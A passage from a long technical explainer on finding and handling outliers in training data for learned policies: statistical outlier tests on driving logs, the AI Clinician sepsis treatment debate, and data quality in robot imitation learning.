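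The MAD also fails on driving data when the brake is off in more than half of the records, because the median and the MAD for braking are then both zero and the formula divides by zero. Some software replaces the zero MAD with a tiny number, which makes every touch of the brake an extreme outlier.

### Masking and swamping

The value 9.5 has a low z-score because of masking, in which outliers make one another harder for a test to detect. Fences resist masking only while outliers make up less than about a quarter of the data. The table shows the effect of replacing the 1.3 with a third hard stop, of 8.5.

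| Test | Two hard stops | Three hard stops |
|---|---|---|
| z-score of 9.5 (cutoff 3) | 1.97, flags none | 1.58, flags none |
| Upper fence | 1.75, flags both | 19.75, flags none |
| MAD score of 9.5 (cutoff 3.5) | 37.8, flags both | 37.8, flags all three |

A test that checks for one outlier at a time may stop before it has removed anything. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a software guide from the US standards institute, gives an example with 54 values. The largest has a score of 3.12, just under the 5 per cent critical value of 3.16, so repeating a single-outlier test finds no outliers. The generalised version keeps removing the most extreme value, up to a maximum number that the analyst sets, and computes a score each time. It then counts as outliers all the values up to the last one whose score exceeds its critical value. In this example that is the third value, so the test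 finds three outliers.

It also works on the braking values. The first score is 1.97, well below the critical value of about 2.29. With 9.5 gone, though, 9.0 scores 2.66 against a critical value of about 2.2, and the test flags both. (The critical values are approximations that NIST considers reasonably accurate from about 15 values upwards, so with ten they are only a rough guide.)

Swamping is the opposite error, where outliers make normal records look abnormal. Suppose the data contains the eight gentle values and 9.5, and an engineer tests for exactly two outliers. Such a test can compare the scatter of all the values with the scatter left after removing the two most extreme. Removing 9.5 reduces the scatter so much that the test classifies both removed values as outliers, even though the second is an ordinary 0.8 or 1.3.

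### Tests on several measurements at once

An ISO standard on outliers, *Statistical interpretation of data*, deals mainly with single variables, but a driving log has many, and a record may be unusual only in how its values combine. Suppose brake-pedal pressure and deceleration usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one record has pressure two standard deviations above average and deceleration two below, a three-sigma rule applied to each variable separately would miss it.

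The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x is the record's list of measurements, m is the list of their means, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. A record in which pressure and deceleration are both two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. The record with high pressure and low deceleration has a distance of 8.9, far above the usual cutoff of 2.7 for two variables. It might come from a broken pressure sensor, or from a car sliding on ice while the driver brakes hard.

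The cutoff assumes that ordinary records form a single elliptical cloud and roughly follow a normal distribution. If m and S come from all the data, outliers stretch the ellipse until it includes them. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates this masking with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary distance flags none of the wines, while a robust version shows seven clear outliers.

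The robust version computes m and S from the h most tightly clustered records, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm starts with a few random records, computes m and S from them, keeps the h records closest to m by the distance above, and recomputes. Each round makes the cluster tighter or leaves it unchanged. Because these rounds can settle on a subset that isn't the best, the algorithm repeats them from many starting points.

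Setting h at about half of the records gives the most protection against outliers but discards much of the information. With two variables and clean, normally distributed data, the estimate of the spread is then about as precise as an ordinary estimate from 6 per cent as many records. Setting h at three quarters of the records raises this to 26 per cent. Then bringing back all records within the cutoff recovers much of the lost precision.

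Real driving rarely forms a single ellipse, since motorway driving and parking produce separate clouds. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares each record only with its k nearest neighbours, in three steps:

1. The reach of record p from a neighbour o is the distance between them, or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger.
2. The density around p is 1 divided by the average reach of p from its k neighbours.
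3. The LOF of p is the average density around its neighbours divided by the density around p.

A value near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a much larger value marks an outlier. LOF relies on ordinary records having close neighbours and on k being larger than any group of outliers. In the braking example with k = 1, the only neighbour of 9.5 is 9.0, which is equally isolated, so the LOF is exactly 1 and the hard stop looks normal. With k = 2, the second neighbour is 1.3, which lies in a dense group, and the LOF rises above 20. Exact duplicates are also a problem, because enough copies make the average reach zero and the density infinite.

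An isolation forest doesn't use distances. It picks a measurement at random, cuts the data at a random point between the lowest and highest value, and continues to cut each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An outlier usually needs few cuts. After many such trees, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h)/c(n))

where E(h) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the average expected for n records. A score close to 1 indicates an outlier, and ordinary records score about 0.5 or less. The method assumes that outliers are few and easy to separate with cuts along single measurements. For the braking values c(10) is 3.86. The first cut nearly always falls in the wide space between 1.3 and 9.0, and the second separates 9.0 from 9.5, so 9.5 needs about two cuts and scores 0.70. A combination such as high pedal pressure with low deceleration is harder to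 isolate, because neither value is extreme by itself.

### Too many measurements

Distances become less useful as the number of measurements grows. Suppose a record is ordinary except for one reading 6 standard deviations above the mean, which contributes 36 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. With two unrelated measurements, an ordinary record has an average squared distance of 2 and the cutoff is 7.4, so the test flags the faulty record at about 37. With 500 unrelated measurements, the average is 500 and the cutoff is about 564, so the faulty record passes at about 535.

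The covariance matrix is also harder to estimate. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five records per measurement, or over 2,500 records for 500 measurements. Camera images have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so engineers usually have a network compress each image into a shorter list of features first. This helps only if the features preserve whatever makes the record unusual. If the network never learned to represent a child between parked cars, an image of one may have nearly the same features as an image of any other street.

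### Guessing the share of outliers in advance

Most of these methods require an estimate of how many outliers there are, which is part of what the engineers are trying to find out. Engineers often have to give detection software an expected share of outliers, and the software sets the cutoff to flag that share. When the ten braking values are ranked by MAD score, a guess of 10 per cent flags only 9.5, a guess of 20 per cent flags both hard stops, and a guess of 30 per cent also flags 0.8, an ordinary gentle stop. The output can't show which guess was right, because the software always flags the share it was given.

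The robust covariance estimate has the same problem with h. In *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, Li and Jin (2026) note that bringing records back later doesn't remove the influence of the first choice. Their method tries every h from about half of the records upwards and measures the distance to the nearest record left out. That distance tends to rise as the subset takes in ordinary records and fall once the subset starts taking in a separate group of outliers, so the method stops at the first clear peak.

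The method was tested on measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, with each set treated separately. It chose h = 99 for the genuine notes and 85 for the counterfeits, although the standard formulas give the same h for both. After the final step it kept 95 genuine notes, compared with 91 under the standard choices. The choice of h therefore affects how many notes are kept, but nobody knows which notes within each set are truly outliers, so the test can't show which result is correct. The proofs also assume that the data form a smooth, elliptical cloud with a small amount of contamination at a single point, which is much simpler than a driving log.

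Another option is to estimate the share of outliers while training the model. *Mixture-model likelihoods for outlier detection* (Cowley, 2022), a blog post from Secondmind, does this for the power of an electric motor at different currents. The model assumes that each value comes from a very broad distribution with probability w, and otherwise from a normal distribution around the predicted power. Training estimates w and gives each record a probability of being an outlier. In the first example, 0.5 per cent of the records were outliers, and the estimate was 0.46 per cent. Cowley then kept the same outliers but gave the ordinary records a more lopsided distribution, and the estimate rose to 4.3 per cent because the model counted ordinary values that didn't fit the normal distribution as outliers. Braking is lopsided too, with many gentle stops and a long tail of hard ones, so this method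 could well mistake hard braking for contamination.

Some tests are less affected than others by a wrong guess about the number of outliers. The generalised test from NIST needs only a maximum number. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) reports simulations in which a maximum of 40 per cent of the data worked about as well as a maximum of 5 or 15 values when there were few outliers, and better when there were more. This supports setting a high maximum, at least for single measurements that follow a known distribution.

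### Detector benchmarks

For several years, researchers mainly compared detectors on *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. It scored them by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal record, so guessing scores 50 per cent. None of the 14 unsupervised detectors, which use no labelled examples, was significantly better than all the others. In tests on synthetic anomalies, the best detector depended on the kind of anomaly. LOF was best for records that were odd only compared with their neighbours, and a simple nearest-neighbour distance was best for records far from everything else. LOF did badly on anomalies that formed a cluster, as the braking example with k = 1 would suggest.

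With only 1 per cent of the anomalies labelled, most methods that combined labelled and unlabelled records beat the best unsupervised detector. Han and colleagues also repeated the anomalies up to six times, which lowered the median score of the unsupervised detectors by 16 per cent but hardly affected methods that used labels. Upsampling emergencies in a training set would have the same effect, so engineers should run unsupervised tests before they upsample.

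*MacrOData* is much larger, with 2,446 datasets. Ding and colleagues criticise ADBench for including near-duplicate datasets and for relying too much on anomalies that look like random noise in every measurement, which favours simple distance methods. They compared 14 detectors, and the table shows the average ranks of some of them. An average rank of 1 would mean that a detector was the best on every dataset.

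| Detector | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained network | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Group of models built from several bell curves | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained network | 5.22 |
| LOF | Local density | 6.20 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts | 9.56 |

The pretrained networks have learned from many other tables and need no tuning on a new one, which helps when there are no labels to tune with. The ranking uses the older methods' average performance over many settings, so a well-chosen setting could do better. OutFormer's narrow lead also needs independent confirmation, because the same group probably built both the detector and the test. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which appears to be the paper that introduced OutFormer, presents two of the three parts of *MacrOData* as its own benchmarks.

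These rankings are only a loose guide to cleaning, for two reasons. First, detectors in the standard *MacrOData* split learn from normal records alone, whereas an engineer cleaning a driving log has faults mixed in with the normal records. Second, the largest collection of real anomalies consists of records with labels such as "fraud", "failure" or "attack". Many of these are correct records of rare events, so a detector can do well on the benchmark by flagging records that a policy needs.

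### A sensor fault or an emergency stop?

The MAD score of 38 clearly shows that 9.5 is unusual among the ten values, but not why. As with the sudden drop in the radar gap described earlier, a loose wire and a driver stopping for a child would produce the same numbers, so no test on those numbers can tell the two causes apart. GraphPad's *How it works*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, similarly states that no calculation can establish for certain whether an outlier comes from the same population as the other values.

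A second sensor can help catch errors. If the brake log shows 9.5 and a separate accelerometer shows 1.1, the brake log is probably wrong. The two sensors have to be independent, since a shared power supply can disturb both at once. Sensors can also disagree during a real emergency. If a car calculates its deceleration from wheel speed and the wheels lock on ice, their speed drops almost instantly and the log shows violent braking, while the accelerometer shows that the car is barely slowing down. In that case, engineers should correct the deceleration but keep the record of the emergency.

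Tests of whole sequences also compare a reading with the seconds before and after it. Braking at 9.5 metres per second squared for one second reduces a car's speed by 34 kilometres per hour, so a speed log that falls from 60 to 26 confirms that the car braked, while one that stays at 60 shows that the brake reading was false. Similar checks can look for a reading that stays frozen while others change, or for a gap between vehicles that changes by more than any vehicle could move in a tenth of a second. These checks establish what the car did more easily than why it did it. Finding out whether a real stop was a driver's mistake takes camera footage or an incident report.

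People therefore have to review the records that remain unclear, and how the data is presented affects their judgement. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a 1976 experiment by Collett and Lewis in which students looked for one planted outlier among ten numbers. The students did much better when the list was sorted. They were also more likely to call the largest number an outlier when the data varied more, apparently because they looked at the gap between the two largest numbers and ignored the overall scatter. Reviewers of driving data should see every case in the same form, with the same sensors and the same number of seconds before and after.

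Reviewing only the flagged records would miss many errors. In another of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's examples, a wrongly set instrument spoils four of 20 measurements. One of them reads 17.64 among values between 7.36 and 7.92, but the other three look normal. A reviewer who traces the 17.64 to the instrument setting can look up every measurement made with that setting and find all four errors. This works only if the log records which instrument and setting produced each value. Checking a random sample of unflagged records would also help estimate how many errors the tests miss.

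### What to do with a suspicious record

Engineers have five main options, shown here for the braking value of 9.5.

| Treatment | Effect on the record | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The record disappears | The policy may lose its only example of an emergency stop |
| Cap | 9.5 becomes 1.75, the upper fence | A real emergency stop becomes a record of gentle braking |
| Repair | A better estimate replaces 9.5 | An estimate based on neighbouring moments can smooth away a sudden stop |
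| Down-weight | 9.5 stays but counts for less | The influence of real emergencies shrinks too |
| Flag | 9.5 stays, with a mark and a reason | A fault still affects training until someone acts on the mark |

If a second sensor confirms a fault and supplies a good reading, repair is the best choice. Without a good reading, engineers can mark only that value as missing and keep the rest of the sequence. Capping is reasonable when the exact size doesn't affect the right action, as when engineers cap a 300-metre gap at 200 metres. It is a poor choice for emergency braking, because the capped record pairs a dangerous situation with braking that is too weak.

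When the cause of an outlier remains unknown, down-weighting is a compromise. In Cowley's method, a record with a high probability of being an outlier stays in the dataset but has little effect on the fitted curve. Like the robust losses described earlier, this also reduces the influence of genuine emergency stops. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend correcting or leaving out only identified errors and keeping unexplained outliers, even if they look like errors. They also suggest running the analysis with and without the doubtful values. For a policy, this would mean training two versions and comparing them in a closed-loop test. If both drive equally well, the doubtful records don't need more attention, but if the versions differ, it is worth paying someone to find the footage.

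Whatever the engineers decide, they should keep the original file and log the old value, the new value, the rule behind the change and the evidence for it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise recording even outliers with a simple explanation, such as a typing error, because such errors tend to recur. If the log has twenty entries about the same sensor in one week, the sensor probably needs inspecting. Engineers can also use the log and the original file to reverse a bad rule. If they discover a year later that a filter removed real emergency stops, which can make a policy less safe, they can restore those records.

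### Keeping the test data separate

The fences of 0.55 and 1.75 come from ten training records. If engineers calculated them from the training and test data together, information about the test would leak into the training set. Trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the best test score would be worse, because that cutoff may work well only on that test set. Engineers should split the data first, keeping all records from the same drive in the same set, then calculate the fences from the training set and choose between cutoffs on a third set.

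Test data may contain faults too, and engineers can correct those they confirm with independent evidence. But applying the statistical filter to the test set is dangerous, because it can delete the situations in which the policy fails. Suppose a test has 1,000 drives, 20 of which include an emergency stop, and a policy crashes in those 20 and no others. Its measured failure rate is 2 per cent, but a filter that removes drives with hard braking as outliers would reduce that to zero.

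## What does the sepsis treatment policy show about rare patients and rare actions?

Filtering the test data is even riskier in medicine, where past records are often the only way to test a treatment policy. The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London, is a much-debated example. It recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that has begun to damage the organs. Doctors use fluids, given through a drip, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, to treat falling blood pressure, but they disagree about how much to give and when.

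### From hospital records to a recommended dose

The developers used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and took up to 72 hours of records around the estimated start of each patient's sepsis. They divided these records into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as the average heart rate and the total amount of urine. An algorithm then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 patient states.

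Each action combined the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in a four-hour period. Each treatment had five levels (no dose and four dose ranges), which gave 25 possible actions. The developers used 80 per cent of the admissions to count how often each state followed each combination of state and action. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The algorithm then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

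There was little training data for each combination of state and action. The dataset had about 197,000 steps for 18,750 combinations, an average of about ten each, and many combinations had far fewer because doctors mostly use a few common doses.

To estimate the policy's value, the developers averaged the outcomes of real patients with importance weights, a method called weighted importance sampling. In its simplest form, a patient's weight is

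w = the product, over all steps, of (probability that the policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that clinicians take it)

A single disagreement between doctor and policy would reduce a patient's weight to zero, so for this test the developers had the policy choose its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 per cent of the time. If those 24 actions share the 1 per cent equally, one disagreement still makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. The estimate therefore comes mostly from patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends.

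The developers repeated the whole procedure 500 times and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. On a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the clinicians gave them 17 per cent of the time.

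### How the developers cleaned the records

The researchers looked for outliers with histograms and Tukey's fences, corrected errors where they could (such as temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit), and capped values at clinically plausible limits. A blood pressure of 35 may fall outside Tukey's fences, but a plausibility limit keeps it because a dying patient can have a pressure that low. For missing measurements, the researchers carried the last value forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in MIMIC-III from similar records.

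Other errors looked like normal data. If a hospital didn't record its drips properly, its patients appeared to have received no drug, just as if a doctor had decided against treatment. The developers therefore excluded a hospital's data from the second database for any year with fewer than six dose records per patient per day. Together with related checks, this removed 331 of 459 intensive-care units.

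The developers also excluded patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, because decisions about their care no longer aimed at survival. The records did not mark these patients reliably, so the developers removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours.

This rule can also remove evidence that doctors stopped a drug too early. Suppose 100 patients come off vasopressors at the end of their records. Ninety recover, six die after doctors stop active treatment, and four die because the drug stopped too early. With all 100 in the data, stopping appears to carry a 10 per cent risk of death. The rule removes all ten deaths, so the risk appears to be zero. The correct figure is 4 out of 94, or about 4 per cent, but finding it would require knowing why each doctor stopped the drug. Clinicians' notes, which both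 databases contain, might help.

### Sudden deterioration and the no-drug policy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that four-hour averages hide the moments when treatment matters most. Vasopressors act almost instantly. If a patient's blood pressure is 80, falls to 45 for half an hour, and returns to 80 after a doctor gives a vasopressor, the four-hour average is about 76, well above the usual target of 65. The record therefore shows a patient with normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to copy that. No outlier test would flag the record, because averaging has removed the unusual value.

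Their second objection concerned a result in the original publication, where a policy that never gave either treatment scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. The weights can explain this. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no treatment, and have a death rate of 5 per cent, while the other 400 are severely ill, receive treatment, and have a death rate of 40 per cent. Overall, 19 per cent die, so the clinicians' value is 62. The no-treatment policy matches the clinicians' decisions only in the 600 mild cases, so its value is estimated from those patients alone. That estimate is 90, although many of the other 400 would probably die under the policy.

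The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy learned to do nothing, but it doesn't establish that 84.5 is accurate. The developers also acknowledged that little can be inferred about a policy where it differs from the clinicians.

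Jeter and colleagues also objected that healthier patients, who make up nearly two thirds of both cohorts, dominate the model, so it barely accounts for rapid deterioration. When Komorowski and colleagues tested the model by simulating 2.5 million patients, it predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. But average mortality depends mostly on common states, so a model could match it and still be wrong about a sudden collapse.

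### A reconstruction with sicker patients

Jeter and colleagues could not obtain the original code at first, so they rebuilt the system from its description. They used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their policy recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period when blood pressure was below 65. They suggest that the policy learned to associate treatment with death because the sickest patients receive the most treatment.

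The reconstruction did not replicate the original study exactly. About 40 per cent of its patients died, roughly twice the share in the original data. Only 35 per cent of the original patients had received vasopressors. The training set was therefore atypical, like a driving log that contains only hard braking. Komorowski and colleagues objected that it left out patients who never needed one of the treatments, although deciding whether to start treatment is among the hardest decisions in medicine. But because the reconstruction used one-hour steps, four-hour averaging can't explain why the rebuilt policy withheld treatment.

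The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, also objected to drawing conclusions from a single patient, particularly this one. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. The developers thought that some external factor probably explained this and that the patient perhaps should be excluded from the training data. Excluding the patient would be right if the doctors had stopped active treatment. If they had instead judged that this patient could tolerate low pressure, the record is a rare genuine case, but its blood pressure and doses would look the same.

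Leaving low blood pressure untreated is also not always a mistake. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials that found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and evidence that improving short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.

### What excluding rare actions can prevent

The developers' main safeguard was to let the policy choose only actions that clinicians had taken fairly often. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. According to their reply, in 513 of the 750 states clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, they had taken it 5 per cent of the time or less.

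Such a limit prevents the policy from recommending a dose that nobody has tried, because the algorithm would have to guess its value. It gives less protection against rare actions that look good by luck. An average state has about 260 training steps, so 5 per cent is about 13 steps, and the minimum of five is about 2 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of patients in some state die whatever the treatment, and six rare actions have five patients each. The chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, for each action. An algorithm that picks the action with the best survival rate would prefer an action whose patients all survived to a common action with a mortality of 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the six rare actions has no deaths is 91 per cent. With 13 patients per action, this chance falls to 29 per cent, and with 50 it is below 0.01 per cent.

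The AI Clinician estimates survival from the states that follow, which should average out some of this luck. But its threshold is only five steps, which could all come from one patient who stays in the same state on the same dose.

A stricter threshold can also exclude effective treatments that doctors rarely use. If doctors saved three patients from an unusual collapse with a very high dose, the rule would exclude that treatment. Grouping doses more coarsely would give each action more examples, but the policy could no longer recommend precise doses. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) describes the same trade-off in MIMIC-III, where finer dose ranges leave fewer examples to learn from.

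A limit on single actions doesn't ensure that any patient has received the whole course of treatment the policy recommends. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 14 steps, and each agreement is independent, only about one patient in 16,000 will have followed it throughout, and the training set had only 13,666 admissions.

Simulators can hide the risk of untried actions altogether. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark built from MIMIC-III, gives any action with too little support in the data the average result of the permitted actions. The best policies that use only permitted actions are still the best overall, but a policy that recommends a dangerous, untested dose gets the same result as ordinary care.

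### Four unsafe decisions

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later study, shows another limit of excluding rare actions. The team, which included several of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four probably dangerous decisions with help from expert clinicians and counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. The table gives blood pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs more fluid.

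| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7 |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5 |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, low venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8 |
| Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid, high venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4 |

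Doctors gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases with very low blood pressure, so a policy restricted to common actions can still undertreat these patients. This restriction would be more likely to exclude the highest vasopressor dose for patients with high blood pressure, since doctors chose it in only 2.5 per cent of decisions for such patients.

Clinicians made one of the four unsafe decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. It did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the other was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians, so most of the unsafe recommendations remained. One possible reason is that the policy gives the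 same recommendation to all patients grouped into the same state, even if their blood pressures differ.

Some of these decisions may have been right. For example, Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure in patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers counted such cases as unsafe, and the penalty would discourage the policy from copying them. They also acknowledge that some end-of-life patients with untreated low blood pressure must have remained in the data despite the exclusion rule. These patients would make clinicians look less safe and distort what the policy learns. Doctors also left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise relatively well, so untreated patients may have survived because they were less ill.

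A stricter limit on rare actions did not solve this problem in another system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, made recommendations only for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated in different ways, with more than ten patients for each treatment compared. They reduced 102,844 time points to 19 groups, few enough for clinicians to inspect each one. In the two groups with the lowest blood pressure, two of their three policies still recommended no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients often died whatever doctors did, so the data showed little benefit from treating them. As intended, inspecting the groups exposed this recommendation so that doctors could question it.

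Even common treatments may leave little evidence of their effects. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained networks to predict how ill 33,779 patients would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later. Including the doses the patients received hardly improved the predictions, and randomly shuffling those doses made little difference. The treatments surely have effects, and the networks may have failed to learn them. But if the data contains so little information about the doses' effects, much of the apparent advantage of one dose over another could come from chance or from unrecorded differences between patients.

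### How preprocessing and chance change the policy

Developers of such a system make many choices between options that seem equally reasonable. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) changed these choices one at a time in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Their policy was a deep network, whereas the AI Clinician used a table of 750 states, so the results apply to the original system only indirectly. The table shows how often clinicians and the learned policies chose no vasopressor, and how often they chose the highest of the four dose ranges.

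| Policy | No vasopressor (%) | Highest dose range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84 | 4 |
| Main version, one-hour steps | 40 | 16 |
| Main version without past treatments | 0 | 13 |
| Main version, other random starting points | 27–48 | 8–23 |
| Different network for patient history | 23 | 17 |
| Different network without past treatments | 1 | 60 |
| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74 | 7 |
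| Main version, four-hour steps | 29 | 14 |

Leaving past treatments out of the policy's input had the largest effect. The policy then recommended a vasopressor at virtually every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. Vasopressors can cause harm that builds up over time, and a policy without information about earlier doses cannot take this into account. Three earlier systems of the same type had also left out this information.

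Changing the random starting point nearly doubled the share of steps without a vasopressor, from 27 to 48 per cent, although it should not matter. The policies had similar estimated values, which gave no good reason to prefer one to another, even though the choice could determine whether a patient's treatment begins.

The policies were least reliable for unusual patients. Doctors often gave the most severely ill patients the highest doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely did. The policies were also five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for the least ill patients. Lu and colleagues suspect that the networks were extrapolating to treatments that doctors seldom give to these patients.

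### Time steps and exclusion rules since 2025

Most later studies kept the four-hour steps. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, ignores any action that clinicians would take with less than a set probability. They estimated this probability either once, before training, or with a network that kept learning alongside the policy. With the fixed estimate, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the ranking of step lengths changed with the method.

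These results also come from weighted importance sampling, which is less reliable with shorter steps because each patient's weight is a product of more ratios. Sun and Tang capped the weights to limit this. Their comparison also left out some patients for whom short steps might matter most. They dropped records shorter than one step and kept only patients who remained at every step length, so a patient with less than eight hours of records could be excluded from all four datasets.

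Exclusion rules in other recent work have similar effects. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for treatment policies, excludes sepsis patients who stayed in hospital for less than 24 hours or who are missing more than 60 per cent of their data. The first rule removes people who die within hours of arriving, and the second may remove patients whom doctors had no time to measure. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the AI Clinician's rules for selecting patients, which exclude those whose treatment doctors had withdrawn.

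*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimates a policy's value while allowing for treatments that are missing from the records. On MIMIC-III, this could change which policy appears better. Here, too, all 500 stays in the analysis had complete observations at 20 successive decisions, which excluded patients who died or recovered sooner.

Studies that exclude patients by different rules are hard to compare. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that the lack of a standard procedure may have led to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. As with doubtful driving records, researchers could measure a rule's effect by training one policy with the excluded patients and another without them. Clinicians would still have to judge which policy recommended better treatment, because the records show only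 what happened under the treatment each patient received.

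## Which robot demonstrations should be removed?

Researchers can remove some demonstrations from a robot arm's training data, train a new policy and count how often it completes the task. They cannot try a treatment policy on patients just to find out whether excluding some records improved it. The robot experiments show that an unusual demonstration can be valuable and that one that looks ordinary can be harmful.

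Suppose a robot arm learns to hang a mug on a hook from 50 demonstrations. In one, the operator misses the hook, backs away and tries again. The recording is long and jerky, but it may be the only one that shows how to recover from a miss. The other 49 are smooth, but in some the arm passes to the left of a kettle and in others to the right. A policy trained with squared error could average the two paths and steer the arm into the kettle.

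### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, judge a dataset by whether the policy trained on it ends up in situations like those in the demonstrations. Two properties of the data affect this. Action divergence is the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same situation, and it tends to be high when demonstrators act inconsistently. Transition diversity is the variety of situations that can follow the same action, for instance because a gripped object slips by a different amount each time.

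They prove an upper limit on how far the policy's situations can drift from the demonstrator's in a task of T steps:

drift ≤ (1/T) × the sum over steps t = 0 to T − 1 of (T − t) × (average action divergence at step t)

The average covers the situations that the learned policy itself reaches. In a 100-step task, a divergence at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same divergence at the last step, because errors compound.

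Varied situations help, as they did in the bed-making experiment, but if the variety comes from demonstrators acting differently each time, their actions are also less consistent. To separate the two effects, Belkhale and colleagues wrote programs that performed simulated tasks and added random noise in two ways. The noise either moved the robot after the program had chosen an action, so the recorded action was still correct, or changed the action itself.

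When the task was steering around an obstacle, noisy actions were much worse than noisy movement with 10 demonstrations, but only moderately worse with 1,000, because the errors largely averaged out. Noisy movement generally improved the policy, but too much reduced success on a second task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, probably because the data was spread too thinly over the possible situations.

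Human demonstrations are harder to measure. The table shows results for the nut task, with 200 demonstrations from proficient operators and 100 from each of the other groups.

| Operators | Policy's success (%) | Variance of actions | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 58 | 0.073 | 150 |
| Better | 36 | 0.062 | 190 |
| Okay | 12 | 0.099 | 250 |
| Worse | 2 | 0.061 | 350 |

The worst operators were the most consistent by this measure. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators gripped the nut in different places, and suspect that a measure based on single steps misses such differences in strategy. They don't consider their measures a complete account of quality.

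### Influence functions

A more direct approach is to estimate how the policy would change without a given demonstration. Training a new policy for each of 300 omissions would take far too long, but an influence function can estimate all of these changes from one trained policy:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable values, and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on the training record z. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest. Training on z moves θ the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives how far θ moves, which is less in directions where the average loss curves more sharply. The quantity f is whatever the engineers want to predict, and ∇f converts the movement of θ into a change in f.

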